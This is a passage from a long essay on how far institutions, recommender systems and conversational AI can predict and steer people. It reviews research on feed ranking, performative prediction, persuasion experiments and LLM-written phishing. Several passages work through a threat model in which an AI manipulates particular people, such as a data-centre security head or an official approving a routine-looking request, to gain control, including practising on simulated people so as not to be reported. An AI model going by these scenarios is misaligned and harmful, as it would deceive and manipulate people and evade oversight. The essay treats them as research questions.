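No weather model can forecast conditions in Washington on 20 January 2029, but we already know that the American president's term will end at noon that day. Institutions make some events predictable years ahead by setting a plan and giving many people reasons to keep to it. If the official who should sign a document falls ill, a deputy signs it, so the absence doesn't disrupt the plan.

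An institution's procedures usually fix who will make a decision and when, but not what the decision will be. The United States Supreme Court normally finishes its decisions for the year by early July. In 2004 Theodore Ruger and colleagues published the results of a contest to predict its decisions. A simple statistical model that used six facts about each case correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court's ruling. Legal experts were right in 59 percent. The Court overturns most of the rulings it reviews, so guessing "overturn" every time would probably have beaten the experts too.

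A voting threshold can make a group much more predictable than its members. Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to approve a budget, and each member independently has an 80 percent chance of voting for it. The budget passes about 98 percent of the time. But if four members are certain to vote for it and four against, averaging doesn't help, and the result is exactly as predictable as the ninth member's vote. Any procedure that requires one particular person's signature has the same problem.

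A chain of command also leaves fewer decisions to predict. A clerk who receives a properly authorised payment order will almost always pay it, so someone who can predict the order can usually predict the payment. An outsider who knows the procedure knows whom to approach, by what date, and which documents will look normal. Defenders can use the same knowledge to decide where to add a second check.

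Institutions are harder to predict in a crisis, because people may suspend the rules or disobey them. The US Federal Reserve publishes the dates of its eight regular meetings on interest rates well in advance. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it cut rates on the 3rd and again on the 15th, both outside the published schedule, and cancelled the meeting planned for the 17th and 18th.

Emergency rules can keep the next step predictable even after a surprise. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, which hardly anyone had expected. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the 300 members of the National Assembly demanded it. Anyone who knew this rule could foresee that his opponents would try to get at least 151 members into the chamber. Within about three hours, 190 members had assembled and voted unanimously to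 end martial law. Knowing the rule did not help predict whether the soldiers sent to the building would stop them, since each soldier's choice depended partly on what he expected the others to do.

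## What do recommender systems show about predicting and steering people?

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user by predicting how that user will respond. The company that runs it profits from the average response across millions of users, so the system can be wrong about most of them most of the time and still be worth running. Recommenders also provide a great deal of evidence on whether a machine can change what people do by choosing what they see.

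### From a post to a click

Twitter, which has since become X, published much of the code behind its feed in spring 2023. Other large platforms work in broadly the same way, by repeating these steps:

1. **Gather candidates.** Fast, simple methods pick about 1,500 posts that might suit the user from hundreds of millions of recent ones. About half come from accounts she follows.
2. **Predict her response.** A neural network estimates the probability that she will like each post, reply to it, report it and so on.
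3. **Rank.** The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.
4. **Show.** After filters remove blocked accounts and repetition, the top posts appear on her screen.
5. **Record.** The system logs what she does with them, including when she scrolls past.
6. **Retrain.** Engineers update the network on the new records, and the cycle starts again.

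In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts using a score that gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. Suppose a user has a 4 percent chance of liking one post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. Its score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.01, or 0.155. If she has a 10 percent chance of liking a second post but only a 0.2 percent chance of replying, that post scores 0.077 and appears lower. An angry reply counts the same as a delighted one in this calculation.

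Recommender systems usually predict something the user will do within seconds or minutes. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they ranked videos by how long they expected people to watch them, because ranking by clicks favoured videos that people opened and then abandoned. They trained their models on hundreds of billions of examples. With that much data, the system can predict what someone who enjoys fishing videos will watch next without any explanation of why she enjoys them, because millions of similar viewers have already watched or ignored the same videos. Engineers can also show two versions of the system to randomly chosen users and keep the one that has the better effect on what they do.

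A good prediction of the next click can still be a poor guide to what people want. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's system chose for people with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The system favoured angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked to those in the chronological feed.

### How accurate are the predictions?

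The best-known public test began in 2006, when Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by some 480,000 customers. Netflix scored entries by the square root of their average squared error. Always guessing a film's average rating gave an error of about 1.05 stars. Netflix's software had an error of 0.95, and the team that won in 2009 reached 0.857. The winner's average squared error was about two-thirds of that from guessing the film's average, which is a skill of about 0.34. That is better than the 0.2 that researchers achieved when predicting children's school grades six years ahead.

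Some of the remaining error arises because people rate the same film differently at different times. Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver (2009) asked 118 people to rate the same 100 films on three occasions. The typical gap between two ratings of one film by one person was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on how the researchers made the comparison. If each rating is a settled opinion plus a random fluctuation of size σ, the typical gap is √2 × σ, so σ lies between about 0.4 and 0.6 stars. Someone who knew every customer's settled opinion exactly would still make errors of that size. On these figures, inconsistency accounts for between a fifth and nearly half of the winner's squared error, though the estimate is rough because the people in the study were not the customers whose ratings the winner predicted.

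Even this noise can be partly reduced. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, improved his predictions by accounting for people who rate everything more generously on some days. The model could make this adjustment only if it had other ratings from that person on the same day.

Clicks are harder to judge because people don't click on most of what they see. In the search-advertising data that *Performative Power* (2022) uses as an example, people clicked on about 2.3 percent of the ads in the second position. Predicting that nobody will click on these ads is therefore right almost 98 percent of the time. A system that picks ads with twice the usual click rate doubles the number of clicks, though more than 95 percent of the people who see those ads still don't click.

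### Predictions that change what they predict

A recommender system's predictions affect what people do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. If the system predicts that someone will like a video, it shows her the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation service reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called this effect of predictions on outcomes performative prediction and worked out the mathematics for machine learning.

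The problem is much older. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts would inevitably make themselves wrong by changing what people did (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect. If the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after everyone has heard it.

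Suppose a streaming service promotes a new series more heavily the more popular it expects the series to be, and that

share who watch = 0.1 + 0.5 × predicted share.

A prediction of 20 percent comes true, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The service can find this prediction without knowing the formula, by using each result as its next prediction. If it first predicts that nobody will watch, 10 percent do. If it then predicts 10 percent, 15 percent watch, and the next results are 17.5 and 18.75 percent. Each round of retraining halves the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in a similar way for a broad class of models, provided that people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to the model.

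The final prediction is exactly right, but half the audience came because of the promotion. A recommender's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it could have predicted what people would have done without it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express this as two ways to reduce error. Let φ be the model in use now, θ its replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) the behaviour that people show under each. Then

error of θ once in use = error of θ on D(φ) + [error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)].

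An engineer can make the first term small by learning accurately how people behave now. The term in brackets is negative if the new model moves people towards behaviour it can predict more easily. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, though steering in the wider sense doesn't have to make anyone easier to predict.

A model can also seem better than it is because it shaped the data used to check it. If a service never shows a viewer any opera, its records will contain no sign that she might have liked some. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, an organiser who announces that nobody will come to her meeting may well be right, because the announcement puts people off coming.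 In medicine, the aim may be to make a forecast fail. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of predicting that someone is likely to fall ill so that the illness can be prevented.

### Measuring the power to steer

A forecaster whom nobody hears can't change anything. Moritz Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of how far a company can move people, which they called performative power:

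performative power = the largest value, over the actions available to the company, of the average change in people's behaviour.

If the behaviour is whether someone clicks on a certain link, the change is the difference in the probability of a click. The measure is the treatment effect of the company's most powerful available action, counting both increases and decreases, so an experiment on any single action gives a minimum value for the measure. In the advertising data, moving an ad from the second position to the first added 0.48 clicks per 100 views, a 21 percent increase.

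Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the same kind of power for web search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension, which ran for five months from September 2023. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension chose at random whether to alter the results page, for example by swapping the first two results. Each change took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. Nearly all of the 45,625 clicks they analysed came from Google.

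When results appeared in Google's order, people clicked on the first one 43 percent of the time. That figure fell to 24 percent when the extension moved the result down one place, and it fell by 27 percentage points from the original 43 when the extension moved it down two. On average, whichever result came first got the most clicks. On the 3 percent of searches where Google showed a box of products for sale, the lower place and the boxes and ads above it together reduced the first result's clicks by about two-thirds.

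The extension had a substantial influence on people's searches without predicting anything about them, because it made the same swap for everyone. The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain.

People still noticed quality, and they clicked Google's preferred result in first place more often than other results placed there. The researchers kept their changes small because larger ones would have made the results visibly worse. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week for that reason.

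A company's power also depends on how much of the traffic passes through it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a shopping site that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, with 70 percent of those coming when the site is among the top two results. If a demotion cuts clicks by about 53 percent on average, Google could redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or 30 percent, of the site's referrals. They also report that, in a simple economic model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly, grows when a company can personalise its predictions, and falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, but users' ability to leave still limits how much a recommender can steer them.

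### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a much stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a system that maximises clicks will do better if it changes users' preferences to make the users more predictable. He thought that people with more extreme political views were easier to predict, and that algorithms had therefore pushed users towards extremes. If he is right, recommender systems already work around the limits of prediction by changing the people they predict.

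For this to happen, what people see must change what they want, and some of the resulting preferences must be easier to satisfy or predict. The training method must also reward the system for clicks that come long after the change. A system that learns only from the next click has no such reward, though it may still change what people want by accident.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system meant to maximise only immediate rewards can still learn to act in ways that raise later ones. They built a game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its current score should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. They then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best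 fifth. Although each learner was still meant to maximise only its current score, the learners now often cooperated, because those that had cooperated a round earlier tended to have higher scores and so survived.

They then applied the same selection to a simulated news recommender. It predicted clicks more accurately than one without selection, and its simulated users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only once the recommenders were right more than 60 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues emphasised that they had built their users to be changeable, so that a user's interest in a topic always grew after the system put an article about it at the top. The experiment tested whether a training method would exploit this.

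Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell himself, tested something closer to his claim in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and made users choose less randomly in two regions of it. A recommender that maximised engagement over the whole series of interactions drove users strongly towards one region, and one that maximised immediate engagement did so much less. When the recommender showed items at random, users drifted the other way.

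The far-sighted recommender achieved a total engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But the value of what users chose, judged by their original tastes, fell from 1.99 to −0.08. Penalising the system for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations greatly reduced the damage, but lowered engagement to 5.28.

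Both simulations show that the incentive Russell described can affect what a system learns. They can't show how easily real tastes change or whether real extremists are more predictable, because the researchers chose how the simulated users behaved. Carroll and colleagues said that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They also noted that companies increasingly optimise for long-term engagement, so the training methods needed to produce such influence are in use.

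A user may become easier to predict for simpler reasons. The system may have collected more data about her, or she may have found a channel she likes and kept watching it. She may also have stopped looking elsewhere because the recommendations were convenient. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes an experiment in which a Firefox extension showed each participant four versions of the new tab page at different times. The paper reports that recommending pages strongly reduced exploration. People who explore less are easier to predict, as with movements around a city, but their preferences need not have changed.

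A direct test would randomly assign real users to a far-sighted recommender, a short-sighted one or a random one for several months. Researchers would then show every group the same items and compare how accurately one fixed method predicted each group's choices. Without such a result, the incentive Russell describes is plausible, but it is unproven that recommenders have had the effect he claims.

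### Changing real feeds

Most field experiments have instead tested whether a feed changes users' political attitudes. Academics ran the largest with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for randomly selected users over three months, in a study with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, and saw a considerably different mix of political posts. The researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

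In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its normal feed during the election period that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the comparison may have understated the effect of the ordinary algorithm.

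Switching off an algorithm is also a poor way to find out what it did when people first began to use it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, 76 percent of whom had been using the algorithmic feed, and paid each of them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

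People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm gave answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who kept the chronological feed, on a combined measure of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who did not. Their engagement with the platform also rose. Switching off the algorithm had no significant effect on any of these attitudes among people who had started with it.

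The accounts people followed may partly explain this. The algorithm showed somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 17.1 percent compared with 14.6 percent, and many more posts by political activists. People who started using the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had returned to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would still have been 9 percentage points higher because of the accounts they had followed while briefly using the algorithm.

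The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people, all of whom had been using a non-default feed. They may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Most participants also self-reported whether they had kept to the assigned feed. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. The political leaning of X's feed in 2023 may not generalize to other platforms or years.

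Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how people felt about the other political party by reordering their feeds on X. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 users over ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder.

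Piccardi and colleagues chose posts for their likely effect on this attitude. The Meta experiments and Gauthier's measured the side effects of feeds not known to be designed to change opinions. An AI that controlled a feed and optimised it for one belief might have a larger effect than any of these experiments found. However, it would get much poorer feedback than a recommender does, because a change of mind usually can't be observed immediately, as a click can.

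### Training a machine to steer choices

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) tested deliberate steering in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They recorded how people behaved in a simple task and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a chosen result. Using the imitation allowed as many training attempts as the adversary needed. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people, with access to their choices as they made them.

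In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two coloured squares, and some choices paid a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one particular square, but it had to allocate the same number of rewards to each. It tended to assign rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person would probably miss them. People chose the target about 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two squares had seemed equally good.

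In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. The adversary increased mistakes by almost a quarter by reordering the shapes. In the third, people invested money with the adversary. The money tripled in value, and the adversary then decided how much to give back. One version was trained to earn as much as possible for itself over the whole game, another was trained to make the two players' earnings more equal, and both were effective.

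The experiments are good evidence for steering by feedback, since the adversary needed no information about a participant beyond how he was playing. They also answer part of AI Impacts' objection to rehearsing on a simulated brain. The imitation didn't copy any particular person's brain, but it behaved enough like people in general that the adversary's training carried over to new participants.

Few real decisions resemble these tasks. The participants repeatedly faced the same choice, for small rewards, and the adversary controlled everything they learned about the options. They couldn't ask a friend or look up which square gave more reward. A mobile game that controls when players win prizes is fairly similar. By contrast, a bank employee deciding whether to approve an unusual transfer rarely faces that choice, already knows a good deal about it, and can call someone to check.

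### Attention, choices and beliefs

Recommenders are best at influencing attention. Position alone changed which search results people clicked on, and the choice of feed changed how long they spent on Facebook. An AI that controlled a widely used feed could strongly affect what people notice this week, even if it knew very little about each of them. Without that control, it would compete with everyone else for attention.

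The evidence that people's choices can be steered is strong when the options are close in value and a mistake has minor consequences. Someone who wants an answer to a question may not much care which of two websites provides it, so a small push is enough. Participants in the search experiment and the laboratory tasks weren't asked to break a rule or take a serious risk, so the 70 percent success rate with coloured squares can't be used to estimate how often people would agree to do either.

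Recommender systems have changed people's beliefs least. The effects found on X were small, and the Meta experiments found none. In experiments with nearly 9,000 people, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that slanted video recommendations did little to polarise viewers in the short term. Small average effects can still matter in a close vote among millions. But unlike a persuader in conversation, a feed can't answer people's objections.

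## How far can AI persuasion change what people believe and do?

Researchers have measured how much conversations with chatbots change opinions, in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Before most of their results appeared, some computer scientists argued that even a very capable AI would not be much better than humans at manipulating people.

### Two reasons for doubt

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman reviewed a list of superhuman skills that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought an AI might develop. They were sceptical about one of these, social manipulation, because anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows, they wrote, that an advantage in intelligence soon stops helping.

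Dog owners do get bones back, either by offering something better or by spending a few weeks training the dog to drop things on command. This works because the owner controls the dog's food and can see whether each attempt succeeds. People can also be persuaded by explanations, which dogs can't understand. A man will usually put down his sandwich if someone tells him the meat was recalled. The comparison is more convincing when the target badly wants to keep something and has no reason to trust the persuader.

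The rest of the essay gives a reason to expect AI to be good at persuasion. Barak and Edelman thought AI would have its greatest advantage in short tasks whose results can be graded on their own, and they named marketing as a field where it would overtake people. A persuasive conversation lasts a few minutes, and a questionnaire can measure its effect right afterwards.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that both tasks have a high irreducible error and that people already perform close to the limit.

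The contests described earlier suggest that AI has been closing the gap with the best human forecasters. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about getting people to act "against their own self-interest". They criticised earlier tests in which people only had to say they believed something, or give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. An AI that beat experts at changing opinions would therefore not refute their prediction, but it would undermine their reason for it, by showing that human persuaders are not near the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

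### How far a conversation moves an opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

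The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points relative to the control group, and those with GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points. A single 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions 6.9 points, which is 3.6 points less than a conversation with the same model.

These are average treatment effects, so a shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

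Opinions about famous politicians moved less. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues (2025) randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). After about six minutes, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved towards that candidate, by 2.3 points for one candidate and almost 4 for the other (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Few changed how they planned to vote. When the researchers repeated the experiment for national elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118, the shift was about 10 points.

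In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. They also describe an experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shift was again in double figures. Much of the difference between the two American results is probably because most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024, while fewer had a settled view on psychedelics.

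### Against expert persuaders

These results do not show whether a skilled human would have done as well. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader about one of ten British political issues. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The best human persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win prizes of up to £1,000.

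| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
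| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement after using it was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader in the first two studies separately, and none exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

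The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, doing no better than the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second.

This is some evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who accepted that people are slow but thought speed was irrelevant in most areas. But their prediction also allowed for teams of people with automated tools, which the experiment did not test. The platform disabled copying and pasting, so debaters couldn't paste in paragraphs they had prepared. A campaign office with a good file of prepared answers might come closer to the AI's performance.

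### What makes an AI persuasive

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size but that OpenAI had further trained in different ways. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive.

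The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, which was 7.3 points without it, and 0.6 points to that of commercial models, which was 9.8. With it, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

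Most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it state more checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The 2026 study found the same pattern among people and AIs. An unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and a slowed-down one made about 12. The number of claims alone explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues compared.

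The slowed-down AI's messages were also shorter and slower, so that comparison can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Better evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who told a model to argue without facts and found it substantially less persuasive, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary by the political scientist Lisa Argyle.

When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all their most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30 percent of the system's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average system they tested.

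A model explicitly told to make up information produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that runs out of good evidence has to use weaker material. But errors did the persuader little harm. In the 2026 study, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

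### Does it help to know the person?

The weak results of digital twins would be a serious obstacle to a manipulative AI if persuasion depended on a detailed model of each target. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether personal information makes AI more persuasive by giving some models the age, gender, party and initial opinion of the person they were talking to, along with a short explanation of that opinion. They tried putting this information in the instructions, using it in training, and using it to choose among replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point.

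A simple example shows why the gain can be so small. Suppose that half of all people move 10 points when they hear an economic argument and 8 when they hear a moral one, and that the other half do the reverse. Someone who uses the same argument on everybody moves them by 9 points on average. Someone who always knows which type she is talking to gains 10, only 1 point more. If she identifies the type correctly 70 percent of the time, she gets

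0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

Tailoring a message to each person helps a lot only if people respond very differently to the same message and the persuader can tell in advance which message will work on whom.

Other studies disagree about how well tailoring works. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal information about the participant, but without that information its advantage was too small to be sure of. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments in *Science* found that this kind of tailoring helps slightly, and their estimate is more precise because they were much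 larger.

These experiments support the reply to the chaos argument. The third premise was that people are predictable enough for an AI to influence what they do. In the experiments, an AI needed to know little about a person beyond the fact that they could read English and had agreed to talk. It relied on a prediction about people as a group, that they tend to move towards a position when they hear many reasons for it.

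Knowing the person may matter more in other situations. Years of private messages contain far more information about someone than their age and party, and a manipulator who learns of a secret debt could offer money or make a threat instead of arguing. People also reveal things about themselves during a conversation. The advantage of conversation over a single message might come from this feedback, or equally from having room for more facts. The smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction.

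### Testing messages instead of predicting them

Professional persuaders are bad at telling which messages will work. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,500 people who work in politics to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, then compared their predictions with the results of randomised experiments. The professionals did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public.

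In the same year, Luke Hewitt, Broockman and others analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others. Common theories of what makes a good advertisement were of limited use in identifying them, but a campaign could identify them by running an experiment.

The value of a test is easy to estimate. Suppose the true effects of a set of messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and someone picks the message that scores highest by some method. On average,

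gain over a typical message = r × m × σ,

where r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, and m depends on the number of messages. For ten messages, m is about 1.54. If σ is 1 point, a professional whose guesses have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth gains about 0.15 points.

Now suppose she tests each message on 900 people, whose answers vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each measured effect has a typical error of 15/√900, or 0.5 points, so r is about 0.89. She gains about 1.4 points, nine times as much, without knowing why the winning message works.

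The method of choosing among 12 replies used a model to score them. That model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations in which researchers had measured how far opinions moved. Like a recommender system, it bases its predictions on a large record of trials, so it can be useful in a new conversation as long as that conversation is similar enough to the old ones.

Testing is least useful when the target is one particular person, such as the head of security at a data centre, because he won't answer a questionnaire after each attempt to persuade him. An AI could practise on people in similar jobs elsewhere, but one of them might report it. It could also practise on simulated people, but the simulations might leave out whatever would make the real man suspicious.

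### From opinions to actions

As with intentions, a change in what people say may produce a much smaller change in what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which the two changes were sometimes unrelated. An AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but conversations packed with information, the kind that changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

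Their 2026 study therefore included a test with real money. After a conversation with an AI, a professional canvasser or a control chatbot, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more on average.

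This is good evidence that AI persuasion can affect behaviour as well as answers, but the stakes were tiny and most people approve of the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test applies directly here. The canvassers also had to work by text, without the voice and physical presence they normally rely on.

Very few experiments have tried to make people break an important rule at work. In one, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger telephoned 22 hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor, and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose on an unfamiliar drug's label. The hospital's rules also forbade taking such an order by telephone. Twenty-one nurses were about to give the drug, which was actually harmless, when an observer stopped them.

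Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses went ahead. Eloquence had little to do with either result. The caller in the first experiment gave an order that fitted the nurses' usual way of working and that they could not easily check. He did not try to change their opinion of the rule.

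Deception can also get people to act against their interest without their knowing it. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) had a language model research 101 volunteers online and write each of them an email designed to get a click on a link. Fifty-four percent clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary spam. Clicking on a stranger's link can be very much against a person's interest, but nobody had to persuade the volunteers to accept that risk, because they did not know they were taking it. This is evidence against the dog-and-bone comparison, but the experiment also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the AI only matched trained people.

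An official who would never knowingly hand over control of a system might still approve a request that looked routine. Estimating how often this would happen requires experiments in real workplaces, with the usual checks in place. A 13-point shift on a questionnaire can't be converted into a probability that someone will approve such a request.

### How AI developers test for harmful manipulation

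AI companies have not agreed on whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model did better in tests than its earlier models at talking another AI into making a payment or saying a secret word. Because the target was a language model, these results are weak evidence of how a person would have reacted. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its safety framework and said it would address the problem through its product usage rules.

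Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, as a capability that could cause severe harm if someone used it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level for this capability.

In 2026 Google DeepMind published experiments on more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, health or money with a model, and some then made choices, for instance about simulated investments. When instructed to manipulate participants, the model could change both their beliefs and their choices. Its success varied between topics and countries, and how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A company therefore can't assume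 that a test on one topic holds for another, or measure the danger by counting manipulative sentences in transcripts.

Investing pretend money is still very different from giving a stranger access to a company's computers. Researchers could run a closer test by hiring people to do a realistic job with security rules, then having an AI try to get them to break one.

### What weakens persuasion outside an experiment

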